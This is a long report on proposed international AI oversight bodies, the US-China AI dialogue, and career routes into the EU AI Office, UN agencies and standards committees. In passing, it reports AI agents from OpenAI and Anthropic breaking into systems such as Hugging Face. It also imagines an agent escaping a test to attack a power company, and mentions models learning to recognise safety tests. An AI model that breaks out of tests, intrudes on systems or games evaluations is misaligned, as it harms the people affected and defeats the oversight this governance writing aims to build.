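Olara Otunnu of Uganda, a candidate for UN secretary-general, proposed a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI, which might also write safety frameworks, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and was also a candidate, said in a debate on 23 July that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult. He proposed a platform for agreeing on rules, as Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* reports.

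Grossi is right about small and open-weight models, which thousands of groups can adapt, but he is less convincing on frontier models, because a handful of companies train them in very large data centres. An agency that covered only those companies would have far fewer sites to visit than the roughly 1,400 the IAEA checks.

### How the idea developed from 2023

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel called for an international AI agency in The Economist in April 2023. The next month, *Governance of superintelligence*, by three leaders of OpenAI, made a more specific proposal. It said that projects above some level of capability or computing power would eventually need an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies used the models. Smaller projects would be exempt. So would OpenAI's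 products at the time, because the three leaders considered the risks of existing models similar to those of other internet technologies.

In June 2023 Guterres said he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. The following month he told the Security Council that a new UN body could be modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These bodies do very different jobs, and so far governments have created only an AI counterpart to the IPCC.

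His advisory body considered an agency too. Its 2024 report did not recommend one, but said that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that they did not say what the lines should be. On 24 November 2026, weeks before that deadline, Guterres was still asking the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He no longer specified an agency modelled on the IAEA, which makes his request easier to accept but leaves open who would provide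 the oversight.

### Four designs

The designers of an international AI agency have to decide what it may do, who can belong to it and how to give governments a reason to join. The last is the hardest, because a state that stays out can avoid the burden of regulation and still be made safer by other countries' caution.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies or models. The organisation would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI and assess whether each country meets them. Certified states would ban goods from uncertified states if AI was used anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified states.

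Aviation already works somewhat like this. ICAO sets standards and audits national aviation authorities. The United States separately assesses other countries' authorities against those standards, and if one fails, that country's airlines cannot start new flights to the United States. ICAO cannot fine anyone, but a government that wants its airlines to grow has a reason to hire better safety inspectors.

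The threat's effect depends on which states join first. Suppose an uncertified country exports $10 billion of AI-related goods a year, and meeting the standards would cost it $300 million a year. If certified states buy 2% of those exports, the country risks $200 million in sales and will probably stay out. If they buy 40%, it risks $4 billion and has a strong reason to join. A club of small states would therefore attract few others, but one that included the EU or the United States could grow quickly.

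An import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can see that a machine contains a chip but not whether an engineer used AI to design its gearbox. As more companies use AI in ordinary work, the ban could cover almost everything a country sells. Exporters would probably get their governments to challenge the ban at the WTO, and the importing states would have to defend it under an exception, such as the security exception.

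Haydn Belfield's proposal relies more on chip controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025) begins with national laws that require developers to assess risks, report how they use data centres and get approval for some models. An International AI Agency would monitor these laws and make them more alike. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", a state without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips.

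This is close to the IAEA's original bargain of help in return for inspections. It is also easier to enforce than Trager's import ban, because few companies make advanced chips. But the United States already controls much of the chip supply, so it has little reason to join. China could respond by making more of its own chips, which would give the agreement less influence over the country that matters most after the United States.

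Lewis Ho, Trager and colleagues (2023) compare possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and do not recommend a single agency. Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's AI panel, is one of the co-authors. They describe four models:

- A commission would assess the evidence on frontier AI.
- A governance organisation would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
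- A public-private partnership would develop advanced AI and share access to it.
- A safety project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need.

The UN panel now carries out much of the first function. A partnership that spreads powerful AI models could also spread the ability to misuse them, and a safety project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety research. The comparison is useful because a government can support one function and oppose another. For example, a state might send scientists but refuse to admit inspectors.

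China's proposal is mainly about access to AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be headquartered in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the organization to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China wanted members to cooperate on innovation, bring their rules and technical standards closer together, and help developing countries build their own AI industries.

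This could be the most attractive of the four designs for a government without a frontier developer, because members would receive help and have few obligations. Having so few obligations also makes it a weak safeguard, since the proposal did not include inspections or trade penalties. The host would also strongly influence whose models and standards members adopted. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal refers to "existing international mechanisms" without naming the organisation.

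| Design | Powers | Members | Reason to join | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Monitoring and certifying national rules | States that regulate frontier AI | Access to advanced chips | Little hold over states that make or control chips |
| Trager's International AI Organization | Certifying states' oversight of civilian AI | States that meet minimum standards | Access to members' markets and chips | Little attraction until large markets join |
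| Ho's governance organisation, one of four models | Setting standards, giving help, possibly monitoring | Depends on the functions that states choose | Technical help and a say in the rules | Monitoring needs consent from frontier states |
| China's proposed organisation (2025) | Coordinating policy and sharing technology | Open to states generally | Training, technology and influence | No means of checking compliance |

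In Trager's and Belfield's designs, foreign inspectors would check that the national regulator does its job, rather than routinely enter a company's laboratory. That makes the designs more acceptable to governments, but it also means trusting each regulator. A government secretly helping its companies break the rules could pass an assessment limited to its laws and paperwork.

### Does the UN deal only with the effects of AI?

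In July 2026 Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argued that the UN has focused on the wrong stage of AI, because its reports, ethical principles and summits deal with how societies receive the technology. The UN has almost no presence where companies train, test and release frontier models, and no multilateral body has staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

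Accascina gives the example of the American government, which used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline everywhere and two weeks later let about 100 American institutions use it. One government made a decision that affected users around the world. British and American institutes also test frontier models through voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance.

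He proposes that the UN start small by setting up a permanent evaluation unit with resources it already has, such as its International Computing Centre. The UN would invite developers to extend their British and American agreements to the unit. Developers would gain a certificate of good conduct that more countries trust, and might avoid separate tests in each market.

This proposal is the cheapest and the easiest to try, but companies could decline to take part. The US government could also forbid them to share a model, much as its restrictions delayed the EU cybersecurity agency's tests of Mythos. The UN would also have to compete for scarce skilled evaluators with the European AI Office, which already struggles to find enough of them.

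Accascina's criticism has become slightly less accurate since July, because the UN panel's September brief analysed how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the panel could not require the company to hand over its logs.

### Governments disagree about the danger

International AI inspections are hard to design because governments disagree about what inspectors should look for. At the UN, American diplomats object to rules that might slow their companies, China emphasises help for poorer countries, and European leaders worry about loss of control. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan said that too many international efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" or showed the influence of Chinese companies, according to Transformer.

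States can sign the same treaty for different reasons. The superpowers supported the NPT largely to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, while many other members wanted civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly offer chips or training to governments that are less worried about the risks.

Another approach is to start with the few dangers that everyone recognises. Speaking to the Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested targeted agreements, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for loss of control and a system for notifying other states of serious incidents.

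Governments could agree on the biological ban quickly because they have largely done so already. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits such weapons whatever tools people use to make them. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining. A new ban would add most if it included the verification that Amodei also wants, but governments find verification the hardest part to accept.

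### Would the United States and China admit inspectors?

According to the UN panel, the two countries together have 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The IAEA can do useful work even though the nuclear powers open only selected sites, because its main task is to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agency that gave these two countries the same exemptions would miss most of what it was set up to check.

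Neither government has shown much interest in admitting inspectors, and the White House rejects any global regulator. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that verification was practically impossible because the most advanced work may be secret, AI has many users, and it is easy to build into other systems. Researchers have proposed technical answers to some of these problems, but governments would still have to agree to use them.

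Accascina replies that nuclear inspection looked just as unlikely in 1953, and the IAEA opened four years later. His comparison leaves out a failed US proposal from 1946 for an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused to accept it while the United States still had its bombs. The IAEA succeeded partly because its founders asked for much less, and most countries did not agree to full inspections until after the NPT of 1968.

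The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty may be a better precedent for AI. From 1988 it let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites at short notice, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. They did not need an international agency, and each accepted visits because it got the same right in return. Missiles are much easier to count than computations, but the treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks when both sides want the result.

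The IAEA's record also supports modest expectations for an AI agency. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration but could not stop the country from building a bomb. An AI agency might likewise give governments a warning that they fail to act on.

### Speed

Frontier developers replace their models every few months, while the Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years to negotiate and was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. An agency with inspectors would probably take longer to set up, since governments would have to agree on access, secrecy and funding as well as principles.

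AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, favours spending less effort on new institutions. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that negotiations would last years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing AI and hacking laws now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Governments could enforce these laws while they negotiate. His advice is also less useful to countries such as Barbados, which have little power over a foreign developer.

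The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers one model for keeping a treaty up to date. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds all of them without a new agreement to ratify. An AI treaty could let its members lower a computing threshold in the same way. However, the ozone negotiators had a clear target and only eight chemicals to regulate at first, and manufacturers were developing substitutes.

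### One agency or several

Governments are already building or proposing several smaller arrangements, including the UN panel, the testing network, the Paris call and China's organisation. In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy as a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions without a single centre. AI governance seems to be developing in a similar way.

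Dividing the work among several bodies has advantages. The testing network published a method in seven months because it did not have to settle China's place in the group, and the failure of one body would not end all cooperation. But governments and companies can choose the body with the mildest rules. A developer could sign a voluntary call, cite it as proof of good conduct and refuse an outside inspection.

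Verification is also harder to divide among organisations than research or training. If three organisations each keep a register of advanced chips and none may see the others' data, a company could declare the same chips to all three and hide the rest. A loose system could therefore work fairly well for sharing methods but still need one trusted body, or at least one shared register, to count chips.

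### The US-China dialogue

A global agency would depend on the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI regularly. Senior officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Four days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington.

On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. China said it valued Washington's use of the term but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

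The term "super intelligence" could limit the talks to future systems that far exceed human abilities, while "AI" also covers the models and chips that companies sell today. China has long objected to American controls on chip exports, so it has an obvious interest in the broader subject.

The incident channel may be the more useful part. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a power company's computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack and prepare to retaliate. Through the channel, the American side could promptly explain what had happened, identify the model and tell them how to block it. Officials would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, who sends the message and how soon. These are also among the first questions an international agency would have to settle.

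Sharing such information does not require either country to admit inspectors or to believe the other, but an American official might hesitate to describe a weakness that Chinese hackers could exploit. Past contacts have been fragile. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not reach an agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence ministers.

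## Working at these bodies: jobs, entry routes and likely influence

Before the United States and China can warn each other about AI incidents, someone has to write a definition of "incident" that officials agree on. People do this kind of work as staff of an international body, as delegates of their country, or as outside experts, who are often unpaid.

### Who writes the text

Staff have more control over wording at the European Commission than at the other bodies. They draft the questions, guidelines and decisions that AI developers receive, although senior officials or commissioners approve the important ones. Staff at ISO, CEN and CENELEC mostly organise meetings, run ballots and edit finished texts, so a job at ISO's headquarters gives little influence over what an AI standard requires.

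CEN and CENELEC, like ISO, do not pay the outside experts who write their standards. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) describes a code of conduct under which JTC 21's experts must "work for the net benefit of the European community", even against the wishes of whoever pays their salary and travel. This rule is hard to enforce because an engineer can sincerely believe that what suits her company also suits Europe.

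| Body | Staff | National delegates | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Draft requests, guidelines and decisions | Advise through the AI Board | Wrote the Code of Practice; advise on risks |
| ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC | Organise the work and edit texts | Vote and send national comments | Write the drafts |
| ITU | Organise meetings and publish texts | Propose, draft and approve standards | Draft alongside delegates, mostly for member companies and universities |
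| UN | Prepare meetings and the secretary-general's reports | Negotiate resolutions | Write the AI panel's reports |
| IAEA | Inspect plants and draft findings | Decide on the Board of Governors | Advise at workshops |

### Routes into the Commission

Most Commission staff are permanent officials who passed a competition, and about a third have temporary positions. These proportions come from *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, an essay that current and former Commission staff wrote to recruit other members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways to do good. The table uses the essay's unofficial estimates of pay for officials and contract agents.

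| Route | Who can apply | Usual length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | EU citizens who pass a competition | Until retirement | About €6,000 a month after tax at entry |
| Temporary agent | Normally EU citizens with specialist experience | Up to six years | On the officials' pay scale |
| Contract agent | EU citizens who pass a test called CAST | Up to six years | About €3,000 to €4,000 a month after tax for a former trainee |
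| Seconded national expert | Mainly public employees from EU countries | Six months to four years | The employer keeps paying; the Commission normally adds an allowance |
| Blue Book trainee | Graduates, with a few places for people from outside the EU | Five months | A grant of about €1,500 a month |

In 2026 the AI Office advertised about 40 contract jobs for 2027, which would increase the 71-person staff of its two main enforcement units by more than half. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to express interest by noon on 8 September.

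The technology profile covers ten kinds of specialist. One works on AI safety, including model testing, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and red teaming. Others work on security, computing infrastructure, auditing and forecasting. A social scientist who runs experiments on AI's effects could also apply under this profile.

Applicants need EU citizenship, thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another. They must also register in a separate database for the CAST, a computer-based multiple-choice test. The European Commission searches its list of applicants whenever a job opens and may invite the best matches to a test or an interview. The first contract lasts one year. The Commission has not promised to fill the jobs, because they depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget from 2028.

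A permanent job is much harder to get. The main entry-level competition opened in February 2026, for the first time since 2019. According to the essay, about 25,000 people competed for 147 places on the 2019 list of successful candidates, and the new list has 1,490. If 25,000 people applied again, about 6% would get on the list. By the essay's estimate, departments will hire about a third of the people on the list, so an applicant's chance of a job would be roughly 2%, or 1% if 50,000 people applied.

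Many temporary jobs are never publicly advertised, so people often hear about them during a traineeship. The essay's rough guess is that 10% to 20% of trainees stay on. It recommends applying after a year or two of work, because managers are more likely to keep a trainee who already has useful skills. It also says that technical, legal and economics graduates have an advantage over the many trainees with politics degrees.

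Nationality can matter even among EU citizens. A May 2026 vacancy notice for an AI governance and compliance officer in the Commission's IT department refers to a list of underrepresented member states (European Commission (2026)). Seconded national experts need their own government to agree to lend them. A national AI authority may agree because the expert later returns with enforcement experience.

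### The UN, the ITU and the IAEA

These organisations hire people from all their member states. Their professional grades run from P-1 to P-5, with directors above them. Professional jobs usually require a master's degree, plus two years of experience at P-2, five at P-3, seven at P-4 and ten at P-5. Extra experience can often replace the master's degree. Staff receive a base salary and a "post adjustment" that reflects local prices, so the same grade pays much more in Geneva than in a cheap city.

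Under all three founding treaties, competence comes first in recruitment, but the organisation should also recruit from as many countries as possible. For some posts, the UN Secretariat sets a target range for the number of staff from each country. The formula has long given the most weight to a country's budget contribution, less to an equal share for every member, and a little to population. An applicant from an underrepresented country may therefore have an advantage over an equally good one from a country above its range.

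Graduates have several ways in:

- The UN's Young Professionals Programme is an examination for people aged 32 or under from countries with too few staff. The list of countries changes each year.
- Governments pay for junior professional officers, who usually work at P-2 level for two or three years. Most governments sponsor only their own citizens, but some, including the Netherlands, also sponsor people from developing countries.
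- Internships at the UN Secretariat are unpaid. The IAEA pays its interns a modest stipend.
- Consultants work on a defined task, such as a report. The UN Secretariat normally limits them to 24 months of work in any 36.

The Secretariat aims to fill a vacancy within 120 days but has often taken longer. Candidates who pass the Young Professionals examination join a list and may wait much longer for an offer.

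The IAEA also limits how long people stay. Under its Statute, it should keep permanent staff to a minimum, and professionals usually start on a three-year contract and leave within seven years. This lets people from more countries work there and sends trained staff back to national regulators, but the agency loses inspectors who have learned to recognize false declarations. Nationality also matters for inspectors because a state can refuse to accept a particular person, and in 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors.

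A job at the IAEA could suit someone who wants to design AI inspections later, since few other employers teach people how to check a government's claims by inspecting its facilities. The job doesn't give staff any authority over AI companies.

### Joining a standards committee

Experts normally reach SC 42 or JTC 21 through their country's mirror committee. They apply to the national standards body, join its AI committee and ask it to nominate them for a working group. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* gives this advice to consumer and civil society groups, and adds that a national committee may let members work on both ISO and European drafts in their own language.

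National standards bodies usually charge a participation fee, according to Pouget and colleagues. Germany's DIN usually charges about a thousand euros or more a year for each expert. Britain's BSI does not charge its committee members, although an organisation generally has to nominate them. A British researcher can help write standards for the AI Act because BSI belongs to CEN and CENELEC, but cannot apply for the AI Office's contract jobs.

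Time is usually the larger burden. An expert has to read drafts and answer comments between meetings, and some meetings require travel. According to the European Commission, the EU-funded StandICT programme has supported more than 900 experts with over €7 million, an average of about €7,800 each. That would cover several trips or a few weeks of work, but not the years it takes to finish a standard.

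Marečková, an AI consultant who works with small companies, is a StandICT fellow. She contributes to the JTC 21 working group on trustworthiness, transparency and human oversight. Small companies may rely on the resulting standards to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they can rarely spare an employee to help write them.

As at ISO, organisations can also join as partners or liaisons, without a vote. ANEC has a stronger position because the EU recognises it as representing consumers, and it may send a representative to any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group.

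### How an expert becomes a project editor

The project editor, whom the ISO/IEC Directives call the project leader, keeps the master copy of a draft and proposes how to deal with each comment. The committee appoints the editor, taking into account the nomination made by the project's proposer. An expert who wants the job therefore has the best chance if she helps her national body propose a new standard and asks it to nominate her. She can also volunteer when an existing project loses its editor.

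Anyone who proposes a project first has to persuade experts in other countries to work on it. People probably have to attend meetings for a year or more before colleagues trust them with a draft.

Under the Directives, a project leader must set aside her national point of view. She cannot simply write in her own preferences, because the working group reviews each version. But she usually writes the first draft, and a group that is tired and short of time may accept her wording if it is reasonable.

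### An engineer with EU citizenship

Suppose a Portuguese engineer has tested language models for four years and speaks Portuguese and English. She meets the AI Office's citizenship and language rules. She registers for the CAST, chooses the technology profile and sends the form by the deadline of 8 September 2026. If the Office hires her, she will start in 2027, between about four and almost sixteen months after the deadline.

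If she holds shares in an AI developer, the Office's conflict-of-interest rules could affect which cases she may handle. She will almost certainly earn less than at a frontier company. She must leave after six years unless she has found another way to stay, such as a competition for permanent officials. For two years after leaving, she must tell the Commission about any new job, and it can restrict work that conflicts with its interests.

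If she missed the deadline, she can still register for the CAST, because registration is always open. She could also join Portugal's mirror committee while keeping her job. The AI Office would give her more direct power over developers, but she would have to give up her salary for a one-year contract.

### A policy graduate from outside the EU

A 26-year-old Brazilian with a master's degree in public policy but no EU citizenship cannot apply for the AI Office's contract jobs. She can apply for one of the few Blue Book traineeships open to non-EU citizens, but it is unlikely to lead to a Commission job unless she becomes an EU citizen.

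The UN's Young Professionals examination would suit a Brazilian graduate if Brazil is on that year's list and her subject is on offer. An unpaid UN internship is easier to get but hard to afford. If she needs 2,000 Swiss francs a month to live in Geneva, six months would cost her 12,000 francs before travel. Graduates with wealthy parents can accept an unpaid internship much more easily.

Working for her own government may be the quickest way for her to influence a text. Brazil's telecommunications regulator sends people to the ITU, and its foreign ministry negotiates at the UN. If only two officials handle AI, a junior one may write the first draft of the national position, whereas in Washington she might spend a year preparing notes for somebody else. She could also join Brazil's mirror committee for SC 42, where policy skills are useful for standards on topics such as impact assessment.

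### A safety researcher with four hours a week

A researcher with a few hours a week to spare could begin with the AI Standards Lab, a non-profit that turns safety research into proposed text for standards. Effective Altruism's *Research Volunteers* lists a commitment of two to five hours a week for reviewing drafts and five to ten for writing new ones. The Lab also describes itself as a route to joining formal committees.

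She should then ask her university to nominate her to BSI's AI committee. Four hours a week is probably too little to serve as a project editor, but it adds up to 48 hours over a 12-week enquiry vote, enough to read one draft closely and write a few good comments.

In ISO standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. Suppose a draft standard uses "should" for recording how many times a tester tried to make a model misbehave. An expert working on the draft could propose "shall" instead, because readers need that number to interpret a report of "no dangerous answers found". If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of attempts, a test with ten attempts has less than a 10% chance of finding one, while a test with 300 has about a 95% chance.

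BSI's committee must agree to her comment before sending it as part of the British position. The proposal has a fair chance because it would place almost no burden on testers. Requiring developers to halt a release whenever a test fails would provoke far more opposition, and four hours a week would not be enough time to defend it.

### People and small groups that helped write a text

James Gealy is probably the clearest example of an AI safety specialist with a formal role in writing standards. He leads standards work at SaferAI, a small non-profit that works on AI risk. According to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*, he co-leads the European project on AI risk management and edits an ISO/IEC document on benchmarking and red-teaming advanced language models. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* says he also leads an early project on the safety of AI models,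 systems and applications.

James Gealy spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries before moving into AI, according to his profile on the OECD's AI website. He trained satellite operators and tested spacecraft that supply the International Space Station. That experience is relevant because a spacecraft engineer, like someone writing AI standards, has to write down how a system might fail before anyone has seen it fail.

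SaferAI pays people to draft standards. An AI-generated summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes a full-time job there, drafting for ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, with two to six trips a year.

Gealy's roles show that a small organisation can get its staff into important positions, but not which sentences he changed or whether another editor would have written something weaker. The profiles also probably rely on information from him or his employer.

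Less public information is available about the AI Standards Lab. In early 2024 it advertised for two or three full-time analysts to write text for JTC 21 on subjects including catastrophic risks. The jobs would last 8 to 12 months and pay $25 to $35 an hour. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a $200,000 grant to the Lab. At $30 an hour, that would pay for about 6,700 hours, or three to four years of one person's full-time work, before any other costs. The advertisement describes the Lab's plans and doesn't show whether JTC 21 adopted any of its text.

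The evidence of influence is firmer for MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks and takes part in SC 42 as a liaison. After a meeting in Sydney, MLCommons announced that two standards on testing AI now refer to its benchmarks, which anyone who buys the standards can check. But a standard can refer to a benchmark without requiring anyone to run it. Large technology companies also belong to the consortium, so its success doesn't show that a charity could do the same.

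Trade unions and consumer groups also take part in the process. The European Trade Union Confederation has worked on the European standards for risk management and quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. In 2025 the consumer group ANEC used foundation money to create a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries. ANEC trained the experts, introduced them to AI Office staff and arranged for a checklist on fundamental rights for civil society groups to use when commenting on drafts.

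The EU's Code of Practice may offer better evidence of influence than any of these. About a dozen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it and published successive versions, so outsiders could see how the text changed. But the drafters were responding to hundreds of organisations, and outsiders cannot tell how much any one drafter achieved.

Confidentiality makes individual influence in JTC 21 even harder to measure. Pouget and colleagues explain that experts are not allowed to reveal ongoing discussions or the contents of working drafts. Outsiders have struggled even to learn who the experts are, so campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman. If CEN and CENELEC published old drafts and comments once a standard was finished, researchers could trace a clause to the person who proposed it.

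### Why one person might matter

A few people start each draft, and most of JTC 21's experts do not write any given paragraph. In 2025 its chair said it had over 1,000 experts from more than 25 countries (CEN-CENELEC). For the small group that was to finish the most delayed drafts, CEN-CENELEC wanted experts who were already active. Someone who had joined a year earlier could therefore take part, while a newcomer with better ideas had to wait and comment.

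Useful experience is also scarce. Many of the people who joined JTC 21 had never drafted a standard, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. An expert who understands both model testing and drafting rules can save colleagues months of work. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, makes a similar argument about AI policy in general. Its *Technical governance* describes how American rules of October 2022 restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold, and within months Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers that fell just below it. An engineer involved in writing the rule might have anticipated this.

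At the Commission, a person's influence depends more on her unit than her rank. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* says that fairly junior officials sometimes have almost sole control over chapters of a proposed law, and that staff can influence which tests frontier developers must run. It also says that most Commission jobs have little impact and that outsiders find it hard to tell which units matter. The essay draws on inside experience, but it was written to recruit, and people who believe they made a difference are more likely to write such an essay.

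One essay estimates that only about two dozen people connected with effective altruism work in EU institutions. This is weak evidence of a shortage of safety experts, because many people who care about safety do not belong to the movement. A commenter on the essay said that idealists had long worked in the Commission's health and environment departments without calling themselves effective altruists.

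The essay also argues that a committed person adds a lot because the next candidate would have different values. How much they add depends on who else applied. If the AI Office cannot otherwise fill a job in model testing, a good engineer who takes it adds the full value of her work, but if fifty good engineers apply, she adds only the difference between her work and that of the next best.

An ISO standard can go five years between reviews, and auditors in Seoul and Berlin may use the same clause throughout that time. This increases both the value of a good clause and the harm a bad one can do. For example, a required test that models have learned to recognise could give buyers false confidence for years.

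Someone who has written an audit requirement could also use that skill at a certification body, a national regulator or a company preparing for the AI Act. The same experience helps companies find weaknesses in the rules, so not every such move benefits the public.

### Why the influence may be small

Working groups often remove the demanding parts of a proposal to reach agreement. Pouget and colleagues note that a group may leave out very controversial material, even if the standard then fails to cover everything the Commission asked for. A safety expert could also spend three years on a requirement that the group then weakens to a suggestion.

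She might still count that as success if the alternative was no mention at all. But volunteers have to judge this for themselves, and they have no salary to compensate them if the year is wasted.

Slow hiring reduces what staff can do. The AI Office advertised its new jobs in July 2026, the month the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public. Some of the people it hires may not start until late 2027, by which time frontier developers will have released several generations of models.

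Money is short too. The UN abolished well over 2,000 posts in its 2026 budget. The IAEA director general's chief of cabinet complained that inspectors now had to fly economy class for ten hours before inspecting a nuclear plant, Di Sario reports. Young applicants face more competition from experienced people who have lost their jobs, and applicants who are hired may have less money for travel or equipment.

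The main reason to doubt the influence of these jobs is that the important decisions may be made elsewhere. American export restrictions delayed the EU cybersecurity agency's tests of Mythos for months, and no expert in JTC 21 could have prevented that. The Chinese government can set rules for its own developers without consulting ISO. Someone at a frontier company may be able to change a safety test next week, although her employer can overrule her.

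An American engineer who can get a job at NIST or on a developer's safety team may therefore have more influence there. Most American government jobs are closed to a Brazilian or Portuguese engineer, who may be better placed to work at the AI Office or on a standard than in Washington. The AI Office is one of the few public bodies with legal power over all the major developers that sell in Europe.

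### What career advisers say

There is little advice on working at these bodies. 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* lists the office among organisations whose roles could be especially promising for making advanced AI go well, and highlights the AI safety unit's enforcement work. 80,000 Hours' longer guide to technical governance is mostly about the United States. It warns that pay is well below what companies offer, that jobs are less secure, and that some roles involve more writing and talking than technical work.

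*Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* advises candidates to learn how the EU makes laws before applying for jobs, because its author often met applicants who had not. This advice still holds, although the guide's details are out of date because it predates the AI Office's enforcement powers.

Guidance on working in standards is weaker. *Supporting global coordination in AI development* argues that standards could counter the pressure on competing AI developers to neglect safety, but says the work has a reputation for being dull. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* names ISO, IEC, the ITU, CEN and CENELEC as possible places to work, but adds, "I don't know this path well at all."

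Much of this advice comes from one community, parts of which share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the grant to the AI Standards Lab and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. The advice may still be right, but two recommendations from this network are weaker evidence than two from people who reached the same view independently. Someone considering standards work could learn more by attending a few meetings of a national committee as a guest, if the committee allows it.
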